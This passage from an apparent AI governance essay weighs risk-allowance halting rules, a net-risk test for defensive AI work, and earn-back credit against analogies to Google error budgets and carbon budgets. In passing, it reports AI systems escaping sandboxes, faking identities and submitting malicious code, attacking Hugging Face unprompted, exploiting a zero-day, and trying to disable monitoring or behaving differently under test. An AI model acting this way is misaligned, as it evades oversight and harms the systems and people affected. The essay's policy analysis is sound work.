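Gan also compares the AI Futures Project's options, setting each to delay development by up to a year. Sending all computing power to customers during a pause lowers the 75 percent risk by 12 percentage points, while moving the capability researchers' share to safety lowers it by 55. Floors close to the group's 70 and 25 percent lower it by 59 points. The lag lowers it by only 7 points, even after Gan lengthens it from nine months to 21. In Gan's companion paper on international agreements, a lag raises worldwide risk if a rival keeps racing, because it slows the leader late in the period and lets the rival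 catch up when models are most dangerous.

The effect of a freeze also depends on when it starts. Early in Gan's scenario, the existing models are fairly safe, and a month of research makes everything that comes later safer. By about month 16 of the 18, the existing models are so dangerous that another month of waiting adds more hazard than ordinary safety research removes. This is a difficulty for a rule that freezes capabilities when the risk allowance runs out, because that may happen late. The result depends partly on Gan's assumption that the danger ends once development is complete, which makes finishing quickly look safer than it may be.

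These numbers all rest on judgments. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the one-year limit on delay come from the AI Futures Project's worked example, and the group stresses that it is highly uncertain about how fast AI will develop and how hard it will be to make safe. Gan infers the productivity of safety research, including the halving time of 2.9 months, from the same example rather than from measured progress. The inference treats the group's guess that a risk cap would reduce the danger to 40 percent as the effect of a 12-month pause.

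Other forecasts cited by Gan are much lower, with one estimate of 25 percent for an AI takeover by 2100 and medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers. Lower estimates do not change how productive learn-then-replay needs safety research to be, if regulators lower the ceiling in proportion. Whether early lessons still apply to later models affects the results more. If half of that knowledge becomes useless by the end, safety research has to be 1.07 times as productive as Gan assumes, instead of 0.69 times. If development would take 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the five-year loss of services rises from 13 percent to 43 percent.

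## Allowing only activity that lowers net risk

Some AI work may remove more catastrophe risk than it adds, so banning it would raise the total risk that a halting rule is supposed to limit. Under the third approach, developers whose allowance has run out may continue only such work. The usual candidates are finding and fixing software flaws, safety research, using AI models to monitor other models, and biodefence, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. Some of this work would be useful even after a full stop, to defend against leftover copies of openly released models.

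In Gan's full-speed scenario, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent without delaying any new capability. Customers lose about 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the period. If the starting risk is 25 percent, the same policy cuts it to 14 percent.

The AI Futures Project points out that people can shut down an AI auditor and wipe its memory after an inspection. A company might therefore show an AI auditor secrets it would hide from a human inspector.

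### Google's error budget policy

The closest working example comes from site reliability engineering, the discipline Google developed for running large online services. Each service has a target, called a service level objective (SLO), such as answering 99.9 percent of requests successfully. The error budget is 1 minus the SLO. In *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a service with this target receives a million requests in four weeks, so its budget is 1,000 errors.

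If the service exceeds its budget, it keeps running, but the team halts all changes and releases until the service meets its target again. The only exceptions are security fixes and fixes for "P0" problems, which are so urgent that engineers drop everything else. Thurgood's policy restricts changes because they cause roughly 70 percent of Google's outages.

During the halt, the team must work on reliability if its own bug used up the budget, but it may keep developing new features if the cause was a company-wide network failure. When people disagree about the calculation or the required action, the chief technology officer decides.

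*(Un)Reliability Budgets* (Roth, 2015) describes a quarterly reliability budget in which product managers set the target and an automated monitoring system measures performance. Engineers who want to block a release can point to a target the developers accepted in advance. Developers also become more careful as the budget runs low, because another failure could delay their launch.

Google's freeze policies differ on exemptions. *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* exempts bug fixes only if they address a cause of the increased errors. This rule is a better model for AI than a general exemption for urgent work, because it ties the permitted activity to the risk that caused the halt. Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018), in *Good housekeeping for error budgets*, describe a "silver bullet" exception that gives product managers a very limited right to release a critical feature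 during a freeze, for example before a major conference. Each use counts as a failure, and the team has to investigate how it came about. Whitaker, in *Using SLOs and Error Budgets to Optimize for Reliability*, recommends dividing large services into parts so that teams can freeze only the parts that need it.

Little public evidence shows how well teams obey these policies. *SLO Adoption and Usage in Site Reliability Engineering* (McCoy and Forsgren, 2020) surveyed 572 professionals. Forty-six percent used SLOs, and 90 percent of those took some action after missing a target. The most common response was internal, non-disciplinary action, a category too broad to show whether anyone stopped releasing software. In a 2025 industry survey announced through Business Wire, over two-thirds of respondents said they often felt pressure to put release schedules ahead of reliability. Catchpoint's *The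 SRE Report 2026* found that only 24 percent of teams used SLOs, error budgets or similar targets to detect or limit slowdowns.

Even a written policy may allow releases after the budget is exhausted. *Applying the Escalation Policy* (Tipton and Bramley, 2018) describes a hypothetical case in which another team's faulty update makes half of a service's requests fail for an hour. The outage uses 70 percent of the 30-day budget, and ordinary errors push the total over the limit. Engineers have found and fixed the cause, so they don't block releases if they think it is unlikely to recur. The policy requires a block only if the budget is exhausted and the cause is unknown.

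Hilton and colleagues likewise concede that a month-long freeze after one very bad day "may not be acceptable". They add that if developers keep writing features during a freeze, the backlog reaches users all at once when the freeze ends, and Google expects an unusual number of failures in the following week. According to Roth, a team can also loosen a target it finds too restrictive. Google's *Implementing SLOs* warns of targets "without teeth", which exist without any shared understanding of how to use them.

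This flexibility makes sense for services whose failures are visible and reversible, because engineers can count errors and undo a repair that makes things worse. But an exemption for AI work has to rely on estimates, since nobody can count the catastrophes that a defensive AI model prevented.

### The net-risk test

Let A be the hazard that an activity adds and R the hazard that it removes elsewhere over the same period. The activity passes on average if

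E[A] − E[R] < 0

where E means the expected value. A stricter version uses a cautious bound:

A(high) − R(low) < 0

This compares the highest plausible estimate of the added hazard with the lowest plausible estimate of the removed hazard.

Suppose a developer in the example ledger wants to use an existing model to find and repair software flaws. The model adds 0.00005 of risk a month and removes an expected 0.00012, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.0003. These figures are also invented. Without the defensive work, the remaining allowance of 0.0033 would last 11 months.

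| Hazard removed per month | Net change per month | Result | Remaining allowance lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cautious bound) | +0.00005 | Fail | 9 months |
| 0.00012 (average) | −0.00007 | Pass | 14 months |
| 0.0003 (upper end) | −0.00025 | Pass | 66 months |

The defensive model adds only three months on average. An activity can lower net risk without lowering it enough to keep cumulative risk within the allowance.

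The upper end of the range is also suspiciously good, because it equals the entire monthly hazard from models in use. Claims that each look reasonable can add up to more than the hazard that exists. For example, if three developers each claimed to remove 0.00012 a month from that source, their claims would total 0.00036, which exceeds the source's entire hazard. An assessor therefore has to check all the permitted activities together.

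If the estimates are honest and unbiased, the average is the right test. The range expresses uncertainty about a probability, and with hazards this small, the overall chance of catastrophe depends almost entirely on the average. In that case, banning the defensive model would raise expected risk by 0.00007 a month. The best reason to use a cautious bound is that estimates are likely to be biased, since developers will propose the projects they are most optimistic about. In this example, the model fails the average test if the developer has overstated the hazard the model removes by a factor of 2.4.

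But a cautious bound could block nearly all defensive work, because almost nobody can prove that a project removes any catastrophe risk. A three-month trial might help. It would add at most 0.00015 to cumulative risk, less than 5 percent of the remaining allowance. It would show how many flaws the model found and how many were fixed, though not how much catastrophe risk those fixes removed. An allowance that has reached zero can't cover a trial, so the rule's writers would have to reserve some of it in advance.

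The result also depends on the period over which net risk is measured. Suppose a safety project adds 0.00005 a month to the hazard for a year, then permanently cuts the hazard from models in use by a fifth, or 0.00006 a month. A monthly test would reject the project throughout that first year. Over a longer period, the project breaks even ten months after it ends, provided that people are still using those models.

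Training a new model for defence is much harder to justify. If the developer first had to train the next generation of model in the ledger, which would add 0.0060 to the risk total, the average net saving of 0.00007 a month would take 86 months to offset that. A net-risk rule therefore strongly favours using existing models, or training small specialised ones that add little risk.

Only hazards in the ledger should count towards R. Preventing a natural pandemic would be valuable, but it would not reduce the risk of catastrophe from frontier AI. The same goes for fixing a software flaw that criminals would have used only to steal credit card numbers.

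### What defenders and attackers have gained

The largest recent trial of defensive use began in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic gave about 50 partner organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. The partners were to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers could exploit them with increasingly capable models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity by late May. In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations that met its conditions (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

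Some partners reported large gains. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found about 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found in a comparable scan of Firefox 148.

Finding a flaw doesn't reduce risk until someone fixes it, and a list of unfixed flaws is dangerous if it leaks. Anthropic says that the work of verifying, disclosing and patching flaws now limits progress. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier writes that almost none of the flaws had been patched and criticises the company for withholding details. He also disputes the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. If he is right, defenders could have found many of the same flaws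 without Mythos, and restricting access to it does less to hold attackers back.

After five months, VulnCheck, a security company, compared Anthropic's public records of the project. One record listed 70 entries from the standard catalogue of software flaws, and another listed 82. Neither these nor the listed GitHub advisories added up to the 421 fixes Anthropic had reported. VulnCheck still considers AI tools very valuable for finding flaws. HotHardware reports that Anthropic's scan of over 1,000 open-source projects had flagged 6,202 flaws. If the 421 fixes came from that scan, they covered about 7 percent of the flagged flaws.

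AI systems can exploit software flaws as well as find them. *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (The Hacker News, November 2026) reported that AI agents used a previously unknown flaw in MONAI Label, a tool for annotating medical images, to gain full control of a system. The incident shows that restricting one company's model does not keep such abilities out of use, though one incident cannot show whether attackers or defenders benefit more from them.

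Safety work can also cause harm directly. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) describes an evaluation of a later model by the UK's AI Security Institute. The model created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub, behaviour that Anthropic called severe. Almost anyone would permit evaluations like this one as safety work, but they clearly add some hazard.

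Restrictions may also loosen as models change. In November, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 to approved users and Claude Fable 5.2, a version with stronger safeguards, to everyone. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 was better at finding flaws and escaped from test environments less often (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). Fable 5.2 reportedly blocked 55 percent fewer requests in early tests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*), although Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as before. Fewer blocked requests could mean fewer false alarms or more misuse, so an assessor would need to recalculate the added hazard for each version.

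These results make it plausible that defensive AI work lowers the risk of ordinary cyberattacks, but they don't provide a value for R. Estimating R would require knowing how likely a catastrophe involving AI is to depend on software flaws, and how many of the relevant flaws defenders would fix in time.

### Can developers judge their own work?

The main objection to a net-risk rule is that every developer can believe its own work makes the world safer. Staff who think their company is unusually careful may sincerely conclude that its next model lowers risk, because a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead.

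That argument can justify almost anything. Suppose a developer wants to train the ledger's next generation, which would add 0.0060 to the hazard, and claims that this will stop a rival from building a model that would add 0.0070. If the claim is right, the project lowers the hazard by 0.0010. But if the rival makes the same argument in reverse and both go ahead, they add 0.0130 together, even though each claimed a reduction. A workable test would give no credit for displacing a rival unless the rival verifiably stops.

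Outsiders could do the assessment instead. For its proposed risk cap, the AI Futures Project would give several independent assessors the same access as a company's employees and take a weighted average of their estimates, using the same weights for every company. The group thinks the cap could reward companies for withdrawing a misbehaving model or using a safer but less efficient design, which a simple limit on computing power would not do.

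The group also expects companies to pressure the assessors, and warns that a government could punish a company it disliked through judgments that nobody could prove were biased. Pressure on a single assessor can change an average enough to alter the result. If three equally weighted assessors thought the defensive model reduced risk by 0, 0.00003 and 0.00006 a month, their average would be 0.00003, and the model would fail. A company that persuaded only the most favourable assessor to say 0.00013 would raise the average to 0.000053, just enough to pass. The median would stay at 0.00003. Existing outside reviews provide little precedent for such estimates, since the METR risk report the group cites contains no quantitative risk estimates.

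A closed list of permitted uses would leave less to judgment. The rules might let developers use existing models only to repair software, monitor deployed models and screen DNA orders. Inspectors would check what a company was doing instead of estimating its effect on the world. Google's exemptions for security fixes work in much the same way. The list would also need conditions, because a model that searches for software flaws can also exploit them. For example, evaluations might have to run on isolated computers, and anyone searching for flaws might have to show that the software's owners could fix them promptly.

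Companies would still have an incentive to relabel other work, just as a software team might call an ordinary bug a P0. A fixed list would also leave out some useful projects nobody had foreseen. Something like Google's silver bullet could allow rare exceptions, but for AI an outside body would have to approve them, because a company should not grant its own exceptions.

The AI Futures Project's proposed requirement to publish safety research would also make relabelling less attractive. As an alternative, the group suggests that auditors estimate how much a company's safety research would benefit its own models and adjust the required amount of that research accordingly. Such benefits matter because safety research that also advances capability adds step risk. In Gan's model, committing a fixed share of computing power to safety has little downside unless such spillovers occur.

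Publishing results is harder in cybersecurity and biodefence, because they may help attackers. AI developers could wait to publish a software flaw until the software's owner had fixed it, but the delay makes their claims harder to check. By the time of VulnCheck's review, Anthropic had updated its public record only twice, in large batches, so the listed dates did not show when each finding had become public. Even so, VulnCheck could spot the inconsistencies only because Anthropic had published a record. A permit for defensive work could require developers to report the number of unfixed flaws every month and release the details of each flaw soon after it is fixed.

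## Earning allowance back: the carbon budget as a model

Earn-back credit, the fourth approach, would let a developer regain allowance for new training by improving safety. Climate policy includes a similar idea. A carbon budget is also a fixed total that runs out, and many scenarios for meeting climate targets assume that people will exceed it and later remove carbon dioxide from the air.

### How the carbon budget works

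Long-term warming rises almost in proportion to all the CO2 that people have ever emitted, so each temperature limit implies a total amount of CO2. In *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026) estimate that every 1,000 gigatonnes (Gt, or billion tonnes) of CO2 adds 0.45°C. Human activity had caused 1.24°C of warming on average over 2016–2025, and they expect other gases and changes in air pollution to add about 0.10°C. That leaves 0.16°C before the Paris Agreement's 1.5°C limit, or roughly 360 Gt of CO2 counted from the midpoint of 2016–2025. People have emitted most of that since, leaving about 130 Gt at the start of 2026.

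That figure gives only an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. Better odds require a smaller budget.

| Chance of staying below 1.5°C | Budget from the start of 2026 | Time to use it up at 2025 emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 33 percent | 210 Gt | 5 years |
| 50 percent | 130 Gt | 3 years |
| 67 percent | 80 Gt | 23 months |
| 83 percent | 30 Gt | 9 months |
| 90 percent | 10 Gt | 3 months |

The last two budgets have run out. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects total emissions of 43.3 Gt for the year. Nobody had to stop emitting as a result, because the carbon budget has no halting rule. Whether the budget has run out depends on the required odds of staying within the warming limit, and the same would be true of an AI risk allowance and its limit.

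Budget estimates also change for reasons other than emissions. In November 2026, the Global Carbon Project put the remaining budget at 150 Gt, 20 Gt more than Forster and colleagues had reported in June. Emissions in between can only have lowered the true remainder, so the difference must come from how the two groups estimate it. Earlier revisions were larger. The central estimate has fallen by about 370 Gt since the UN climate science panel's last major assessment, which counted from 2020. Emissions account for about 250 Gt of that fall, and most of the rest came when scientists revised their estimate of how much warming air pollution currently hides.

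### Overshoot and removal

Overshoot means temporarily exceeding a temperature limit, then returning below it by removing more CO2 than people emit. *Overconfidence in climate overshoot* (Schleussner, Ganti and colleagues, 2024) examines how much removal this could take. The researchers ran one emissions scenario through 2,237 versions of a simple climate model, each a plausible account of how the climate responds. The scenario reaches net zero emissions around 2060. In the median version, warming peaks close to 1.5°C and no net removal is necessary, but a quarter of the versions need at least 400 Gt by 2100, or 10 Gt a year after 2060. Schleussner and colleagues recommend preparing to remove several hundred gigatonnes as a hedge, although they doubt that anyone can count on achieving it.

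Actual removal is far smaller. *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Edwards, Geden and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 2.2 Gt a year, about 5 percent of gross emissions. Established methods, mostly involving forests and soils, account for 99.9 percent of this. Newer methods, such as machines that filter CO2 from the air, remove 0.002 Gt a year, which offsets less than 30 minutes of fossil emissions, according to the Global Carbon Project. These methods are growing by 40 percent a year, but companies have recently built only 20 percent of the capacity they planned. By 2050, countries' pledges fall 5.2 Gt a year short of what the most ambitious scenarios require.

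Removal can't reverse all the damage either. Schleussner and colleagues find that each century spent above 1.5°C adds about 40 centimetres to sea level in 2300, on top of roughly 80 centimetres without overshoot. Removal also can't bring back people who die in heatwaves during the overshoot. Bringing temperatures down is still worthwhile, since a slow decline would avoid about 40 centimetres of sea-level rise compared with staying at the peak. For large overshoots, though, removing a tonne may cool the planet less than emitting it warmed it.

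### Has promised removal delayed emission cuts?

Critics worry that the prospect of removing carbon later gives people a reason to emit more now. *Beyond Emissions Trading to a Negative Carbon Economy* (Bednar, 2025) describes how removal entered the models behind the UN panel's scenarios and made increasingly strict temperature targets look feasible, even though global emissions kept growing between reports. This history doesn't show that governments would have cut emissions faster if the models had left removal out.

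*Carbon removal and the empirics of climate delay*, by Markusson, Buck and colleagues, collects case studies from Europe. In Denmark, plans to store carbon in soil as biochar, a kind of charcoal, have helped justify keeping the country's livestock-heavy farming, even though biochar may never reach the planned scale. European Union rules let some carbon removal by forests and other land count against emissions from sectors such as transport. Swiss policymakers said little about how much choice goes into calling an emission unavoidable.

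These cases make the mechanism believable but don't show how large the effect is. Several identify a risk of delay, not extra emissions that have already occurred, and Markusson and colleagues doubt that anyone can isolate the effect neatly. Ampah, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling carbon removal without delaying emission reductions*, conclude that removal could either prolong fossil fuel use or speed up progress to net zero, depending on policy. They favour separate legal requirements for cuts and for removal, so that more of one does not excuse less of the other. Merely telling people that the world needs both probably won't help, and *Beyond 'doing both'* (2026) criticises that message as empty unless somebody explains how to do both.

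### Why a safety gain cannot refund past risk

The most important difference between carbon and AI risk is that CO2 emitted last year is still in the air and can be removed, but allowance used up by past AI risk cannot be recovered. A safety gain only lowers future risk, so it is more like an emission cut than a removal. Likewise, in Gan's model, a late pause cannot repair an earlier breach of the risk ceiling.

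Suppose the developer in the example ledger cuts the monthly hazard of models in use from 0.0003 to 0.0001, which reduces their total hazard over 24 months by 0.0048. If the developer received that amount as earn-back credit, its remaining allowance would rise from 0.0033 to 0.0081. It could then train the next generation, which adds 0.0060, and appear to have 0.0021 left.

But without the safety gain, 24 months of use would have added 0.0072 to cumulative risk and exceeded the allowance by 0.0039. Most of the 0.0048 saved therefore only prevents an overrun. The safer models still add 0.0024 over the period, which leaves 0.0009 for the next generation, or 15 percent of what it needs.

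Counting the gain twice is a mistake. The ledger can record the models' risk at the old rate and credit the saving, or record it at the new rate with no credit. Either method leaves 0.0009 after 24 months. A developer that took the credit and also used the lower rate could train the next generation and run its existing models for another 21 months before its balance reached zero. By then the real total would be 0.0561, a probability of 5.5 percent, excluding use of the new models. The total would exceed the allowance by 0.0048, the size of the credit.

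The 24 months are also arbitrary, and a longer period produces a larger credit.

| Period | Claimed credit | Hazard from the safer models | Truly free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.0024 | 0.0012 | 0.0021 |
| 24 months | 0.0048 | 0.0024 | 0.0009 |
| 33 months | 0.0066 | 0.0033 | 0 |
| 60 months | 0.0120 | 0.0060 | −0.0027 |

At 33 months, the claimed credit would cover the next generation, even though the safer models alone would have used up all the remaining allowance. Even the free amounts for shorter periods are correct only if people stop using the models when the period ends.

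If the allowance has already reached zero, the same safety gain only reduces the overrun during the next 24 months, from 0.0072 to 0.0024.

A gain that also makes the next generation safer is more promising. If the developer's method also cut the hazard of the next training run by two-thirds, the run would add only 0.0020. It would fit within the remaining 0.0033 today and leave 0.0013, enough to run the existing models for 13 months at the lower rate, though risk from using the new models would shorten that period. This requires no credit, because the ledger records only the risk the run adds.

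### Rules for granting credit

A regulator might still want to offer earn-back credit, but it could face the same problems as carbon markets. The first is setting the baseline, an estimate of how much risk the models would have added without the safety improvement. If the developer persuaded assessors that this figure was 0.0004 a month instead of 0.0003, its credit over 24 months would grow from 0.0048 to 0.0072, though the models would be no safer. Assessors should therefore fix the baseline before the safety work starts. They should also assume that the developer already uses every known safety measure it can reasonably afford. Otherwise a company could hold back easy improvements until they earned credit.

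Better measurement can create credits without any real improvement. In one case that Markusson and colleagues summarise, measuring forests more accurately led to more carbon offsets, although the forests stored no more carbon. Similarly, new tests might show that today's AI models were always less dangerous than assessors had thought. Assessors would then need to correct the ledger, including its past entries, but the developer would not have earned a reward. Assessors would also have to make corrections that go against the developer, as the shrinking carbon budget illustrates.

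Additionality means that a credited gain would not have happened anyway. In Gan's model, the ordinary pace of safety research would lower the ledger's monthly hazard from 0.0003 to 0.0001 in about 13 months. A developer that reached 0.0001 immediately would only have brought that improvement forward, so it would save about 0.0010 instead of 0.0048.

A gain also has to last. A forest that earned carbon credits can burn down, and a safeguard on an AI model can fail when someone finds a way around it or retrains the model. If the ledger's monthly hazard returned to 0.0003 after 12 months, the models would add 0.0048 of risk over two years and exceed the remaining allowance by 0.0015. A landowner whose forest burned could pay someone else to remove the same amount of CO2, but a developer has no equivalent way to offset catastrophe risk it has already run. Credit should therefore cover only months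 in which the safeguard has demonstrably worked.

For the same reason, developers should get no credit before they have proof. Training the next generation adds 0.0060 of risk at once, while the safety gain saves 0.0002 a month and so takes 30 months to offset it. A developer allowed to train first would take a definite risk in return for a promised saving. Only a fifth of planned carbon removal capacity has been built, which is a reason not to accept such promises. Carbon Gap's *How to avoid carbon removal delaying emissions reductions* (2023) describes advice to assume that little removal will be available and to set short-term targets for cutting emissions. An AI regulator could likewise plan around existing safety methods without counting on better ones.

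Someone other than the developer has to verify all this. The regulator could also borrow from Ampah and colleagues the idea of setting separate requirements. Developers would have to make their existing models safer by a stated amount each year, and would face a separate limit on new training that safety gains could not raise.

### What would count as proof

A period without a catastrophe is almost no evidence that the hazard has fallen. The chance of going 24 months without one is 99.3 percent at the ledger's old hazard and 99.8 percent at the new hazard. Assessors therefore have to look at smaller failures that could lead to a catastrophe, such as a model trying to disable its own monitoring.

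Before the developer begins work on a fix, assessors could name the failure it is meant to reduce, estimate how much of the monthly hazard that failure causes, and set the test. Afterwards, they would test the old and new versions of the model under the same conditions, with tasks the developer had not seen and with experts trying to provoke the failure. They would also check that the fix had not made other failures more common. Then they would monitor the new version in real use for several months, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

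The tests have to be large. Suppose the old version fails in 3 of 10,000 trials and the new one fails in 1. That looks like the example's two-thirds reduction, but a model with an unchanged failure rate would do at least as well about a fifth of the time. A fall from 30 failures to 10 in 100,000 trials would be convincing.

Even a convincing test measures only the failure it was designed for. If that failure causes half of the monthly hazard, reducing it by two-thirds lowers the total from 0.0003 to 0.0002, not to 0.0001. The models would then add 0.0048 over 24 months, more than the 0.0033 that remains in the allowance. The link between a failure in a test and an actual catastrophe has to be judged, and it will probably be the weakest part of any claim for credit.

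Inspectors can verify that a developer has withdrawn a model much more easily than they can estimate how well a new safeguard works. If they confirm that the developer has shut down every copy, that model's future hazard is close to zero. A rule that demanded strong proof of reduced hazard would therefore tend to reward withdrawal over research, at least until researchers found better ways to measure safety.

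### The incentive to keep improving safety

Defenders of earn-back credit argue, with good reason, that if no safety gain can ever reopen training, a company whose allowance has run out has little commercial incentive to keep paying safety researchers. It may spend the money on lobbying for a larger allowance instead. Safety progress could then slow when the world most needed it, and a halt meant to gain time would do less to improve safety. The incentive may be weak even before the allowance runs out. The AI Futures Project concedes that its monthly risk cap would encourage companies to keep near-term risk low but might not adequately reward long-run safety research.

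The carbon removal market supports this argument. Edwards and colleagues report that investment in newer removal methods depends on expected demand, which has become fragile. Microsoft accounts for 82 percent of purchases of credits from these methods, and when it recently changed its pace of buying, it exposed how much the industry relies on it. WRI's *As the US Carbon Dioxide Removal Market Retreats, Other Governments Step Up* argues that governments need to create demand while preventing removal from delaying emission cuts. Safety research might also struggle to attract investment if nobody had to buy its results.

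One objection to credit is that it creates moral hazard, meaning people take more risks when they expect to escape the consequences. A developer that expects to earn its allowance back has less reason to conserve it. It may train another generation of models now and trust its researchers to earn the allowance back later, much as a government may approve a new power plant because it expects carbon removal to become cheap. The European cases suggest that this can happen without anyone intending it. AI developers might be even more tempted, because the value of a safety gain is harder to check than the removal of a tonne of carbon.

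I would not read the climate evidence as showing that credit always backfires.

The effect depends on the rules, and developers already have a strong incentive to reduce the hazard before the allowance runs out. In the ledger, cutting the monthly hazard to 0.0001 lets existing models stay in use for 33 months instead of 11, which could bring in a great deal of revenue. Once the allowance runs out, governments could fund safety research directly or require companies to pay for it.

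Allowance earned back through safety gains could also come from a reserve set aside within the original total. Developers would have to halt before reaching 5 percent, and could use the reserve only after outside assessors had confirmed a lasting gain. The total would then never exceed what society had agreed to accept. In the ledger, a reserve large enough for the next generation would have required a halt at 0.0453. The developer has already passed that point, so restoring allowance now would raise the limit.

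## The case against an automatic halt

Opponents of an automatic halt want people to decide when to stop, based on the evidence available at the time. Many would still slow AI development. The most prominent of these is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called on companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up, but not to stop training.

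Two developments persuaded Amodei. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the building of better AI. The other is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the internet. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers couldn't have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones they had. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work would greatly reduce the risk.

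*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that companies could not build AI safely.

Amodei also rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, since developers can change the odds. That is a good objection to treating a risk estimate as fixed, but a cumulative allowance doesn't require this, because a safer training run uses up less of it. The disagreement is instead about risk already taken, which counts against an allowance but isn't included in Amodei's five principles for legislation.

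### The five principles

The principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post, summarises most of them:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and the government could block a release or an internal training run.
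3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the same access as employees.
4. A company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones.
5. A qualified agency would block models whose capabilities had outrun their safeguards.

The wait would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could make it much longer. Amodei wants to prevent AI systems from building generation after generation of their own successors without human understanding. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, and Parekh notes that the company can still use the new model for safety and security work during that time.

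Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, replies that 14 days is hopelessly inadequate. If AI escapes human control after six more generations, six such waits would postpone the disaster by 84 days. On the same assumption, the proposed legal minimum would postpone it by 12 to 18 months. Both figures are generous, because a company could keep working with older AI assistants during the wait, as it could during the AI Futures Project's nine-month lag.

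The fifth principle comes closest to a halting rule. Amodei had considered limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research, but Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that he is more enthusiastic about blocking models that lack matching safeguards, because this rewards companies for building safer models. Parekh describes the second and fifth principles together as close to a "license to train", since an agency could stop a training run even without an imminent danger. Amodei therefore accepts compulsory halts for particular models, based on missing safeguards instead of a running total of risk, but he opposes a general halt to development.

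### Lives lost to delay

A halt delays any benefits more capable AI would bring. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, develops the argument formally. He compares launching superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, because about 170,000 people already die every day. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, launching now instead of never raises life expectancy when

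(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Roughly, waiting is worthwhile as long as it saves more people from AI than die in the meantime. About 0.8 percent of the world's population dies each year, or 170,000 people a day. Suppose a launch today carried a 5 percent risk and research halved it annually. The first year of waiting would cut the risk by 2.5 percentage points and the second by 1.25, but the third would cut it by only 0.6, less than the 0.8 percent who would die that year. The best time to launch would therefore be after about two years. If research removed only a tenth of the risk each year, waiting would never be worthwhile. In Bostrom's own results, the best delay is usually under ten years. In many of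 the cases he considers, he favors reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

This reasoning is a serious objection to any halt based on a total. The right length of a pause depends on how dangerous the next step is and how quickly that danger is falling, so the risk people have already survived is irrelevant. In the ledger, the next generation of AI has a 0.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the catastrophe killed everyone, that would be 48 million expected deaths, about as many as occur from all causes in nine months. If this generation of AI would put an end to ordinary deaths, a permanent halt to avoid the risk would lead to far more deaths than it prevented.

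But one more generation is unlikely to do that. If success prevented only a tenth of deaths, the best wait in the 5 percent example would grow from two years to more than five. And a capability freeze would delay only the cures that need better models than today's.

Bostrom's calculation also covers only people alive today. For someone who gives weight to future generations, extinction is a far greater loss than a delay, and Bostrom showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile on that view. He wrote in a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he wouldn't defend counting only present people as the correct perspective.

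The argument that delay is harmful is thus mainly about how large the allowance should be. Someone who accepted Bostrom's 97 percent could set the allowance at a cumulative hazard of about 3.5, almost 70 times the ledger's limit. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a much lower risk, of a few percent, could be a rational gamble for humanity, though its author calls any such estimate very speculative.

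### Rivals, uncertain figures and new evidence

Amodei's concern about authoritarian states limits how long a halt could last. In a passage quoted in Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), Amodei writes that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead. He puts the American lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. If Chinese developers didn't wait too, delays of 60 to 90 days per generation would use up that lead in two to six generations. This is an argument against any long halt by one side, automatic or not, but it no longer applies if rivals verifiably stop too.

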